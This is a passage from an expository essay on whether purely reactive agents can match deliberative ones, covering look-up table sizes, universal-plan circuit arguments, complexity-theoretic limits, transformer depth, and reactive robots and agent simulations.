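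A table that covers only half of all possible conversations, on the grounds that people don't always answer sensibly either, still needs half the storage. The space saved would extend the conversation by just 0.06 seconds. A judge can also detect poor coverage by sampling. Shieber calculates that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting through more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones.

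People evidently don't converse by looking up whole conversations. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer found that people memorise nearly two bits per second, whether the material is words, pictures or music. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of ten, and a conversation table of 10⁹ bits would cover only the first six words.

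Shieber's calculation supplies numbers for Sloman's remark about the universe. An hour of talk by the judge amounts to 60,000 bits, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. If a human-like creature needed a separate stored reaction for each of them, Sloman's remark would hold without the word "probably". The creature would also have to respond to what it sees. Even low-quality compressed video can take 400,000 bits per second, and at that rate a tree of possible inputs would fill a store of 10¹²⁰ bits in about a thousandth of a second. Most of the differences between those inputs don't affect what a person does next, but a table with a separate line for each input can't use that fact to save space.

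### Tables that people have built

Programmers have been able to build very large look-up tables for board games because a player can mostly ignore how a game reached its present position. The table therefore needs one line per position instead of one per history.

*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents a table that gives the outcome of every position in Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Böck's table is 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core. Until then, researchers had thought a complete table was infeasible, although programs could already find the best moves by searching.

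For chess, tables exist only for the end of the game. An endgame tablebase gives the outcome of every position with a small number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. A program builds one by working backwards from checkmates and other known wins. revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, gives the number of legal seven-piece positions as 423,836,835,667,331. The tablebase stores its information about them in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, and took five months to generate.

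An eighth piece increases the number of positions about ninetyfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. In February 2026, Lichess, in *Op1*, released a table of the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, except for very lopsided ones. The table covers 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and takes up about 69 terabytes. According to Lichess, a complete eight-piece table is "not on the horizon".

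The partial table contains only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, yet it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. A table can be much smaller if it only has to handle likely inputs, as with the courier's list in a building where the staff only lock whole corridors. Limiting the inputs this way shrinks the conversation machine's table less, because Shieber's figure of one bit per character already excludes nearly all the strings that no judge would plausibly type.

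A tablebase lists outcomes, so a program that plays from one works out the position that would follow each legal move, looks them all up and picks the best. Sloman would probably call this comparison proto-deliberative, since each alternative is only one move long. Storing the best move for each position would make the comparison unnecessary.

In *Checkers is solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues combined a table with a much deeper search to prove that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The researchers stored the outcomes of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, about one position in 13 million, in 237 gigabytes. From positions with more pieces, their programs searched forward until they reached stored positions.

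The result is a strategy that never loses from the starting position, whereas the table for Connect Four gives the outcome of every position. A strategy covers far fewer positions, because it needs a reply to every move an opponent might make but can leave out positions reached only through moves it doesn't use. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that storing every line of the proof down to the endgames would have taken many tens of terabytes, more than they had, so they kept only the top of the proof, about ten million positions. When a user follows a line beyond that point, the program repeats the search, which takes about two minutes.

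### Lines and rules

The size argument rules out a reactive system that stores every response separately, because on any plausible estimate of what the universe can hold, such a system could not store enough responses for a few minutes of ordinary conversation. But a long list can be stored in much less space if its entries follow patterns. The seven-piece chess table needs only about a third of a bit per position because a compression program can exploit such patterns. If the courier always went north when the north door of its room was open, and otherwise went east if it could, that one-sentence rule would replace all 2.7 × 10¹²⁶ lines in its list of first moves for the 15 × 15 building.

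The searching robot's map and program are also a compact form of the list of shortest routes. A human brain fits inside a skull and produces human behaviour, so that behaviour cannot require a separate entry for every case. Both systems search or deliberate, but the size argument does not show that every compact system must. To rule out a purely reactive human, Sloman would also have to show that no reactive rule of manageable length gives the same responses.

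## When a compact rule can replace the table

Planning researchers argued about compact reactive rules more than ten years before Sloman's paper. A typical planning program of the 1980s started from a known situation, worked out a complete sequence of actions and carried it out, which went badly if anything unexpected happened. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the program only a goal. The program would work out in advance how to react in each situation it anticipated, and the robot would then react as planned to whatever situation it was in. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and saw it as a compact representation of all the ordinary plans for reaching the goal.

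Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such a plan would almost never be compact. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions the agent can perform immediately. "Stop and think" does not count as such an action, so a universal plan is close to Sloman's purely reactive system, except that the plan has no memory. Ginsberg then asked how large a circuit would have to be to compute such a function.

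### Counting circuits

Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each report yes or no. If every combination of readings can occur, the robot can face 2ⁿ situations. A rule for whether to act assigns a yes or a no to each situation, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. That is 16 rules for two sensors, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five.

The number of small circuits grows much more slowly. A gate with two inputs can be one of 16 types, since it has to give a yes or a no for each of four input combinations. In a circuit of *g* gates, each input of each gate comes from one of *g* + *n* places (a gate or a sensor), and so does the circuit's final answer. There are therefore at most

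16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

circuits of this size, and each computes at most one rule. To cover even half of the rules, the logarithm of this number has to reach 2ⁿ − 1:

4*g* + (2*g* + 1) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ 2ⁿ − 1

This requires *g*, the number of gates, to be roughly 2ⁿ/(2*n*) or more. For a board with 40 doors, that is about 15 billion gates. Fifteen billion gates are enough for fewer than one rule in 2^(25 billion). Claude Shannon used the same kind of count in 1949, and it needs no unproved assumptions.

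Ginsberg concluded that the size of a universal plan generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Allowing the robot to be slightly wrong about how far to move doesn't help, because a circuit that only decides whether to move at all already needs exponentially many gates. He thought real tasks would need circuits as large as the average function does, and used chess as an example, since shifting one piece by one square can completely change the right move. He was criticizing agents that have a response ready for every possible situation, and had no objection to preparing for all the reasonably likely ones.

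The argument is weak because it applies only to "most" cases. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, as Ginsberg pointed out, so the count seems to rule out planning too. He replied that people evidently solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods because the world behaves in predictable ways. But if the world is predictable enough for a small planner to work, a small reactive rule may work too.

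### A stack of 45 blocks

David Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) replies that the count applies whatever the inputs and outputs are, not only to sensor readings and actions. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because most functions of a million pixels need astronomically large circuits. Vision is possible because seeing is not an arbitrary function. Most arrays of pixels never occur, and those that do fall into categories, so a system can process all the arrays in a category the same way.

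Ginsberg had proposed a test case in which a system must stack nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves the problem by copying any stack it is shown. Its control circuit has 152 gates, and he ran it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways.

Blockhead manages with so few because it attends to only a handful of blocks at a time. Its visual system has five markers it can place on points in the image. The control circuit first moves one marker to the bottom of the stack it has to copy. It reads the label there and has the visual system put a second marker on another block with the same label. A third marker moves up from that block until it reaches empty space, then drops back to the top block of the pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something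 is on top of the wanted block, so Blockhead puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the wanted block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up to the next label. Blockhead never registers which blocks are in the way, because it would put them on the table whichever they were.

Chapman insisted that Pengi, an earlier program of his with the same design as Blockhead, was not reactive, because it had memory and could respond differently to the same input. Both programs are reactive in Sloman's looser sense, because the marker positions are internal states that trigger further reactions, and Blockhead never compares two courses of action.

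The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which reads the positions of the blocks straight from the simulation. Ginsberg had objected to the same omission in an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson, whose robot had a special sensor that showed which block to move next. A designer can make any control circuit small by moving the planning into the sensors. But Blockhead's visual operations are much simpler than Nilsson's sensor. Finding a block with a given label takes work roughly proportional to the number of blocks, so the complete system is still tiny compared with a table of 10⁵⁶ lines.

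Schoppers explained the saving more generally in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). He first corrected the count for worlds in which many combinations of readings never occur. With *w* possible situations, the size of an average plan grows as *w*/log *w*. A world of *N* blocks has about *N*^*N* situations, yet the size of his universal plans for it grew only as *N*³. Nine blocks give about 387 million situations, but a plan size on the order of 729. He attributed the difference to variables. A rule about "the block on top of the one I need" covers every block that could be there, whereas a table needs a separate line for each.

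He also derived a formula for other domains that raises the average size to the power 1/log_*p*(*p* + (*b* − 1)*v*). Here *p* is the number of conditions an action requires, *v* is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and *b* is the number of things each variable could stand for. If *p* is three, *v* is one and *b* is ten, the power is about 0.44, and a plan of a billion items shrinks to roughly ten thousand. If no condition introduces a variable, the power is 1 and the plan doesn't shrink.

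By then the two sides had moved closer together. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) had defended universal plans as stored reactions that use more memory to save time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes such stores, which cover only some situations and mostly hold the results of earlier planning, from pure reactive plans, which must cover every situation and are the kind Sloman's claim is about.

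### Two errands for the courier

Whether a compact rule exists depends on the task, and two similar errands can differ greatly. The courier's delivery is an easy one. If the rooms are numbered, the robot's possible moves can be recorded in a connection matrix, a square array of 0s and 1s with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if the robot can get from room *i* to room *j* in at most one move. Squaring the matrix means writing a new array with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if the robot can get from *i* to some room *k* in at most one move, and from *k* to *j* in at most one more. The new array shows which rooms are within two moves of each other. Squaring again extends the range to four moves, then eight, 16 and 32. No shortest route through 25 rooms takes more than 24 moves, so five squarings are enough to determine whether an open route exists.

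Each squaring of a matrix for *N* rooms takes *N*³ gates that compute "and" and nearly as many that compute "or". The number of squarings grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so the whole circuit has polynomial size, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of *N*. To find the shortest route as well, the circuit must pass on distances instead of 0s and 1s. For each route, it adds the lengths of the two halves, and it keeps the smallest total. The robot then goes through any open door that leads to a room nearer the office.

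Another circuit uses far fewer gates. It marks rooms in rounds, as the searching robot does, but works outwards from the office. Each round takes 160 gates in the 25-room building.

| Building | Marking rooms outwards: gates | Rounds | Squaring (is there a route?): gates | Squarings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3,900 | 24 | 153,000 | 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 72,000 | 99 | 14 million | 7 |
| 15 × 15 | 377,000 | 224 | 182 million | 8 |

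A courier with one of these circuits doesn't need a table too large to fit in the universe. It is debatable whether the courier is purely reactive. Signals pass through the circuit once, from the board to the motors, with no loop and no working memory. But one of the wires carries a 1 exactly when a robot in room 7 could reach the office within five moves, which is a fact about a hypothetical situation.

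Now suppose the courier has to visit every room it can reach and return to the post room in as few moves as possible. With all 40 doors open, the shortest round takes 26 moves. With some doors locked, the length of the shortest round is hard to determine. If the courier can reach *k* rooms, a round of exactly *k* moves would have to pass through each of them once. Alon Itai, Christos Papadimitriou and Jayme Szwarcfiter proved in 1982 that deciding whether a grid has such a round is NP-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which one can quickly check a proposed solution.

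A reactive rule for the shortest round would take the board, the current room and a list of the rooms already visited, and return the next move. If a polynomial-size circuit could compute this rule, following it around the building and counting the moves would show whether a round of *k* moves exists. Every problem in NP would then have polynomial-size circuits.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if small circuits could find short rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy groups questions into classes by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". "Is there a round of at most 30 moves?" has no switch, while "For every way of locking the doors on this list, is there a round of at most 30 moves?" has one. Each further switch seems to produce harder questions. With such circuits, the question about the doors would amount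 to "Is there a small circuit that, for every way of locking these doors, produces a round of at most 30 moves?", which puts "there is" first. Reordering questions in this way would reduce any number of switches to one, which corresponds to the second level. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

The hard part is making the round as short as possible. A robot that remembers where it has been can enter any unvisited room next door and, when there is none, go back the way it came. With this rule it visits *k* rooms and returns in 2(*k* − 1) moves, less than twice the minimum. The result also concerns how the work grows with the size of the building, not the difficulty of any particular building. The best known methods for grids sweep across the plan column by column, and their work multiplies with each added row rather than each added room, so a computer can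 still find the shortest round in buildings of moderate size.

### Small, fast and complete

Bart Selman found the same contrast in the blocks world in 1994. He proved that for some goals, no small, fast universal plan can produce the shortest sequence of moves unless every problem in NP has small circuits. Blockhead is not a counterexample, because it isn't designed to minimize moves.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some planning domains have no universal plan that takes up polynomial space, chooses each action in polynomial time, and reaches the goal whenever it is reachable. This holds even if the plan may take an inefficient route to the goal.

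The proof turns logical formulas into planning tasks. A formula with *n* variables consists of clauses, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In the planning task, one kind of action sets a variable to true or false, another ticks off a clause that has become true, and the goal is to tick off every clause. The starting situation specifies the formula, so one universal plan would have to handle all formulas with *n* variables. No solution takes more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, so one could run the plan to the end to find out whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

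Jonsson and Bäckström show that the problem disappears if the plan may be either large or slow. A large plan can be a decision tree that checks one fact after another. With 100 facts it reaches an answer after 100 checks, but it may have 2¹⁰⁰ branches. A slow plan can be an ordinary planning program that starts afresh in every situation, finds a shortest plan and outputs only its first action. It must find a shortest plan because otherwise the agent might keep undoing its last move. The decision tree generalizes the look-up courier, and the planning program generalizes the searching courier. For the hardest domains, the choice Sloman describes between a vast store and deliberation is therefore provably unavoidable, provided the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

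Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, found a restricted but still very hard class of problems for which small, fast universal plans exist if the plans can choose actions at random. Each choice is fast, but the agent may need an enormous number of moves. In tests, their program was neither consistently faster nor consistently slower than a conventional planner.

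Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) proved in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* that, again unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial amount of stored information per domain can make it quick to decide, for every start and goal, whether a plan exists. This information could include useful subroutines or solutions to past cases. The result holds however the information was obtained, so it would also apply to hints from evolution or training. In another of their constructions, every task is solvable and all the difficulty is in choosing the first action. That action commits the agent to a formula being satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the rest of the plan proves the choice correct. An algorithm that could always produce the actions of some plan quickly, one after another, would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

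A plan's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a pile of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. Bäckström and Jonsson list it as a case where a very long plan has a compact description. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc.

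### How firm the limits are

All these limits on size, except the one from the counting argument, rest on conjectures. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that P ≠ NP was still unproved on 24 November 2026, and he put his confidence in it at 96%. Most of the results on reactive plans need a stronger assumption, because P could differ from NP even if NP had small circuits that no one could construct quickly.

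Conjectures of this sort can turn out to be false. For decades many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm for satisfying formulas with three-part clauses takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. OpenAI published a refutation too, but Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only begins to do better than trying every possibility at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, far more than any computer could hold. The refutation removes the basis for claims that certain rules must grow exponentially, but it doesn't provide a usable rule or affect the results about the polynomial hierarchy.

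The limits proved on general circuits for particular functions have been very weak. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by proving that a certain function of *n* inputs needs about 3.1*n* gates of the kind Ginsberg counted. Much stronger limits hold for circuits that only add and multiply. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, so at least one natural task has no compact rule of this restricted type. If a matrix records which of *n* couriers can carry which of *n* parcels, its permanent is the number of ways to give each courier one parcel.

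Complexity theory cannot settle Sloman's claim because its limits apply to rules that solve every case, and no human does that. A reactive system only has to match what a human deliberator can work out with one brain in one lifetime. Any computation that takes a limited time on limited hardware has a compact circuit, built by copying the hardware once for each moment and having each copy pass its state to the next. With one copy for each second, an 80-year life would need about 2.5 billion copies of the brain's circuitry. At 1.4 kilograms each, they would weigh 3.5 million tonnes.

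Signals would pass through this absurd object once, without loops, and it would respond to any course of events as the person would have. It would easily fit into the universe. Sloman could fairly object that it still deliberates, since some of its layers would build and compare alternatives as the brain does. His claim would then be that every rule small enough to fit must deliberate somewhere inside. A lower bound on the size of rules cannot establish that, because it is a claim about how compact rules are organised.

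### One pass and many steps

A pile of 2.5 billion brains is also extremely deep. Real systems that react in a single pass have a modest, fixed number of layers, which restricts them further. This limit on depth matters only if the system must also be compact, because an enormous circuit can implement a look-up table in a couple of layers, one to recognise each situation and one to collect the answers.

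In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed stack of layers and then outputs one token, which is a word or part of a word. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute everything the transformer computes in one pass. The circuit uses threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

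Even the courier's easy errand probably lies outside this class. Eric Allender and colleagues showed in *Planar and Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (2009) that deciding whether a grid-shaped maze has an open route is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which would surprise most complexity theorists, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide this in one pass for buildings of every size. A given transformer may still handle every building up to some size.

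Repeated squaring suggests that a little extra depth lets a system handle much larger problems, since a building with four times as many rooms needs only two more squarings. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that transformers can decide whether two points in a network are connected if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Some limits on what a fixed number of layers can do have been proved without assuming any conjecture. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates need exponentially many gates to tell whether an odd number of their inputs are on, although threshold gates make this easy. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit for transformers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). Their task is a chain of look-ups, with each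 result showing where to look in the next list. An *L*-layer transformer that reads its input from left to right cannot follow a chain of *L* steps unless its width grows as a power of the input's length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

A transformer can also get more time by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back as input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* steps. Roughly, it writes the output of one gate at a time and looks up earlier outputs when it needs them. About 3,900 steps would be enough for the courier's route through 25 rooms. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a logarithmic number of steps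 adds little, while a polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, a transformer therefore still can't find the shortest round in a polynomial number of steps.

Sloman's reactive systems may contain loops, so they are not limited to a fixed depth of computation. When a reaction changes an internal state and so triggers the next reaction, the system gains time to compute, just as it would by writing down a step. The wall-following courier solves mazes of any size with four possible memory states because it handles larger mazes by walking longer.

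### Rules for whole domains

How often real tasks have compact rules is partly an empirical question, and researchers in generalised planning look for such rules systematically. They aim for a single policy that solves every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects, the starting situation and the goal (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024, *The Universal PDDL Domain*).

A standard example from Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner is clearing everything off a particular block. The policy uses only the number of blocks above the target and whether the gripper is holding anything. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above the target, the robot takes an action that reduces their number. If the gripper is holding a block, the robot puts it down somewhere else. These two rules work for any number of blocks in any arrangement.

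In *Learning General Planning Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021), Guillem Francès, Bonet and Geffner describe a program that discovers policies of this kind. It generates a large pool of candidate features from the domain's vocabulary, then looks for the simplest set that separates good moves from bad ones in a few small problems. The program found general policies for several standard test domains. The researchers did not require the policies to be optimal because many domains have no compact general policy that is optimal, as one would expect from Selman's result.

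When a compact optimal policy exists, a neural network can sometimes learn it. Simon Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), trained networks to estimate the distance to the goal. The agent compares the states one move ahead and takes the action that leads to the lowest estimate, which Sloman would call proto-deliberative. Theory predicts that these networks can express only features definable in two-variable logic. The networks learned optimal policies in the domains where such features are sufficient, and failed in domains that need three variables.

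A system that reasons at length can also write the rule that a reactive system follows. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2024), Tom Silver and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to write a short program that would solve every problem in a domain without search. They tried this in seven domains, returning error messages to the model when a program failed. Two example problems were often enough for GPT-4 to write a program that also solved new problems in the same domain.

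## Tasks where reacting matches or beats planning

Small reactive rules were already steering robots around offices while planning researchers were arguing about how large such rules would have to be. Rodney Brooks built one of the first of these robots, Allen, at MIT and described its design in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Most mobile robots of the time took in a scene, built a model of it, planned a path and only then moved. Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart worked this way around 1980 and advanced about a metre every 10 to 15 minutes. On outdoor runs, the shadows shifted while the program was computing, so the model no longer matched the scene when the Cart moved.

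### Robots without a map

Allen's lowest layer keeps it from hitting things. The layer treats each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined push. A separate module stops the motors if something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen stays put in an open space and backs away from anyone who walks up to it.

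The next layer picks a random direction about every ten seconds. It adds this direction to the lowest layer's combined push and sends the result to the motors in place of that layer's own command. Brooks calls this replacement suppression. The top layer looks for a distant open space, steers towards it and tracks its progress from the turning of the wheels. Its heading suppresses the random one but is still added to the pushes, so Allen can swerve around a person in a corridor and carry on towards the far end without working out a new route. All three layers run at once, so if an upper layer is slow or breaks down, the ones below it still steer the robot away from obstacles.

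The modules in these layers are small finite-state machines that send each other short messages and share no description of the office. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that a robot doesn't need one because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it correctly and often enough.

Herbert, a robot Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from desks by reacting to what it sensed. When Herbert had driven up to a can, the arm began to reach because the wheels had stopped turning. The modules that steered the wheels sent it no message. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, and then the arm pulled back. If someone put a can straight into its hand, Herbert would take it away, whereas a robot blindly following a plan would have kept reaching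 for the one on the desk.

Each of Herbert's actions changed something its sensors could detect, which triggered the next action, so the robot didn't have to store its place in a sequence. This works only if the robot can sense the relevant fact when it acts. For example, a courier robot whose board hangs in the post room can't see the board from two rooms away, however often it checks its sensors.

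### A penguin, some bees and a great many blocks

Philip Agre and David Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays a video game by reacting. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can both kick a block so that it slides, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. A conventional planner would have given every block a name and coordinates, and updated the coordinates whenever a block slid. The bees also move partly at random, so a long plan would seldom have stayed valid.

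Pengi identifies blocks and bees by their role in what the penguin is doing, rather than by individual names. Examples are "the-block-I'm-pushing" and the bee on the far side of the block beside the penguin. A visual marker sits on whatever currently fills the role, so the same reaction works for any bee and any block in that arrangement, anywhere in the maze. Schoppers's universal plans used variables to save space in much the same way, but Pengi never has to work out which particular block a variable stands for.

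Pengi can also trace the line along which a block would slide and check whether a bee is in the way. The line represents something that hasn't happened yet, which brings the program close to Sloman's boundary between reactive and deliberative systems. But Pengi looks only one kick ahead and doesn't put together a sequence of moves, so Sloman would at most call it proto-deliberative. Agre and Chapman admitted that their first version played badly. Pengi is evidence that role-based reactions can keep up with a crowded, fast-moving game, but not that they beat a good planner at it.

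### Earwigs and people

David Kirsh answered Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He granted that a creature can control a startling amount of activity without thought if its senses are tuned to the properties that matter for its task, but he denied that this approach extends from insects to most of what people do. He held that some kinds of perception, learning and control need concepts, and that concepts make other kinds much easier. A creature with the concept of a cup can recognise the same cup from a new angle and take it into account when it's in a closed cupboard.

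Kirsh listed activities he thought reactions alone could not organise. They include dealing with others whose behaviour people have to predict, taking precautions against dangers they can't yet see or hear, and following new recipes or advice, which requires understanding a situation from another point of view. He also listed talking, making music, and solving problems such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in another pot. He accepted that all of these activities depend on reliable low-level control.

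In *How Much is Enough?*, Thornton (1994) considers an agent that receives eight numbers from 1 to 9, the coordinates of four points, and has to respond if the points form a rectangle. No single number shows whether they do, so an agent that reacts to particular values needs a separate entry for every rectangle. Thornton puts the number of entries at well over a million. That is too high, because four of the numbers fix the other four under his rule, which leaves 9⁴, or 6,561. With coordinates from 1 to 1,000, there would be a trillion. Thornton shows that an agent can replace the whole list with four tests of whether two numbers are equal. He takes this to mean that purely reactive agents can cope only with primitive surroundings. But an agent that runs these tests and then responds is following a compact reactive rule.

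Kirsh's point about information beyond the senses is harder to answer. Maja Matarić, also in Brooks's laboratory, addressed it with a robot called Toto, which she described in the early 1990s. Toto followed walls by reacting to them. It assigned a small module to each new landmark it detected, such as a corridor, and linked the modules of neighbouring landmarks. When someone sent Toto to a landmark, that landmark's module emitted a signal that spread along the links, and the robot set off in the direction from which the signal reached it. The courier circuit that marks rooms outwards from the office works the same way, so Toto is a similar borderline case of pure reaction.

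Toto could head for places it couldn't see because it stored a map, though no central program read it. Defenders of Brooks can answer many of Kirsh's examples by adding internal state like this, but each addition makes the robot rely less on the world as its own model. Prediction is easier to handle than Kirsh's list suggests, at least in simple cases.

### Collecting and surviving

Matthias Scheutz and his colleagues ran simulations in which reactive and planning agents faced identical layouts. In *Many is More*, Scheutz and Schermerhorn scattered items over a square 800 units wide and measured how long one to five agents took to collect them all. Their reactive agent works much like Allen. Items attract it, obstacles and other agents repel it, and it moves in the direction of the combined force. The deliberative agent remembers where items are, plans a route to the nearest one and replans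 if another agent gets there first. Both kinds of agent retreat by reflex when a collision threatens.

Each kind also had a version that used simple prediction. This version finds the item nearest to each of the other agents and ignores that item if the other agent is closer to it. The researchers also computed the best possible solution by trying every way of dividing up the items and every order of collecting them. The table gives average times, in simulation steps, for runs without obstacles.

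| Agents | Reactive | Deliberative | Reactive with prediction | Deliberative with prediction | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,948 | 1,487 | 1,950 | 1,490 | 1,261 |
| 2 | 1,388 | 1,059 | 885 | 860 | 639 |
| 3 | 976 | 827 | 582 | 602 | 432 |
| 5 | 756 | 622 | 410 | 413 | 290 |

An agent working alone finished 24% sooner if it planned. In a team of five, prediction mattered far more than planning, and when agents could predict, the planning and reactive kinds performed indistinguishably. Adding five obstacles barely changed this, with times of 425 and 412 steps. The reactive agents anticipated what others would do just by filtering what they responded to, without storing any description of the others' goals. Such anticipation was the first item on Kirsh's list. The filter works because every agent goes for nearby items, and it would fail against an agent that was bluffing.

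These deliberative agents planned how to reach the nearest item but not the order in which to collect the rest. The best possible solution includes that order, and a team of five following it took about 29% less time than a team of either kind of agent with prediction. Those times exclude computation, which becomes unmanageable as the number of items grows.

Scheutz and Schermerhorn's reactive agents store no layouts and use the same three numbers, the strengths of the pull and the two pushes, in all of them. They are a counterexample to Sloman's claim, which Scheutz and Schermerhorn repeat, that a reactive architecture needs storage space in proportion to the number of problems it solves. Choosing good values for both reactive versions took 650 experiments of 38 runs each, so much of the effort went into the design. With some settings, a lone agent failed in every run because the obstacles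 repelled it more than the items attracted it.

Sensing range also matters. In *Social, Physical, and Computational Tradeoffs in Collaborative Multi-agent Territory Exploration Tasks*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz varied it from 100 to 800 units in a similar task with ten checkpoints and five obstacles. Differences between reacting and planning appeared mainly in small teams and at longer ranges, which give a planner more information to use. Longer range could also slow plain reactive agents, because distant checkpoints pulled them off a direct course to near ones.

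In the same experiments, a reactive agent's computation grows in proportion to the number of objects around it, whereas the planner's can grow exponentially. Schermerhorn and Scheutz therefore included only reactive teams in their cost analysis. Five agents with prediction needed 401 steps with a sensing range of 500 and 1,255 with a range of 150. When prices rose steeply with range, the shorter-range team gave the best value, but it was too slow if the job had to be finished within 1,000 steps. The researchers made up the prices to illustrate the method, so the example doesn't show which robot to build.

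In another series of simulations, described in Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, agents must survive on an unbounded plane with scarce food. They forage, reproduce and sometimes fight over what they find. The score is the average number still alive after many generations. Some agents are reactive, with attractions and repulsions of fixed strength. Others are "affective", meaning that an internal state changes those strengths. For instance, food attracts an agent more when its energy runs low. Affective agents are still reactive in Sloman's looser sense. The deliberative agents plan routes to food and water.

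Scheutz, Sloman and Logan (2000), in *Emotional States and Realistic Agent Behavior*, found simple affective states "surprisingly effective" under certain conditions. Across several studies, very simple planning did not improve survival, and it did worse still when the experimenters divided performance by the processing required. Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, similarly reports that affective control had a large advantage over much more sophisticated planners in environments with little or no structure, provided the processing required for deliberation was counted.

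That proviso matters a lot. Scheutz concedes that most of these studies used a single overall cost and did not separate the cost of maintaining a component from the cost of running it. How badly the planners did therefore depends partly on the costs the experimenters assigned them. Planners also have little to plan in an environment with little structure, because the best route to food is close to a straight line.

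Survival counts can be noisy too. In the 2004 paper, Scheutz compared agents that became readier to fight after bumping into others with agents that lacked this "anger" mechanism, and counted survivors after 10,000 steps, averaged over 40 runs. At the best settings, more of the angry agents survived, but the difference did not reach the 0.05 significance threshold (p < 0.09). This is weak evidence that anger helps survival, and it can't show how reacting compares with planning because neither kind of agent planned.

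### Hunted in the open and in the undergrowth

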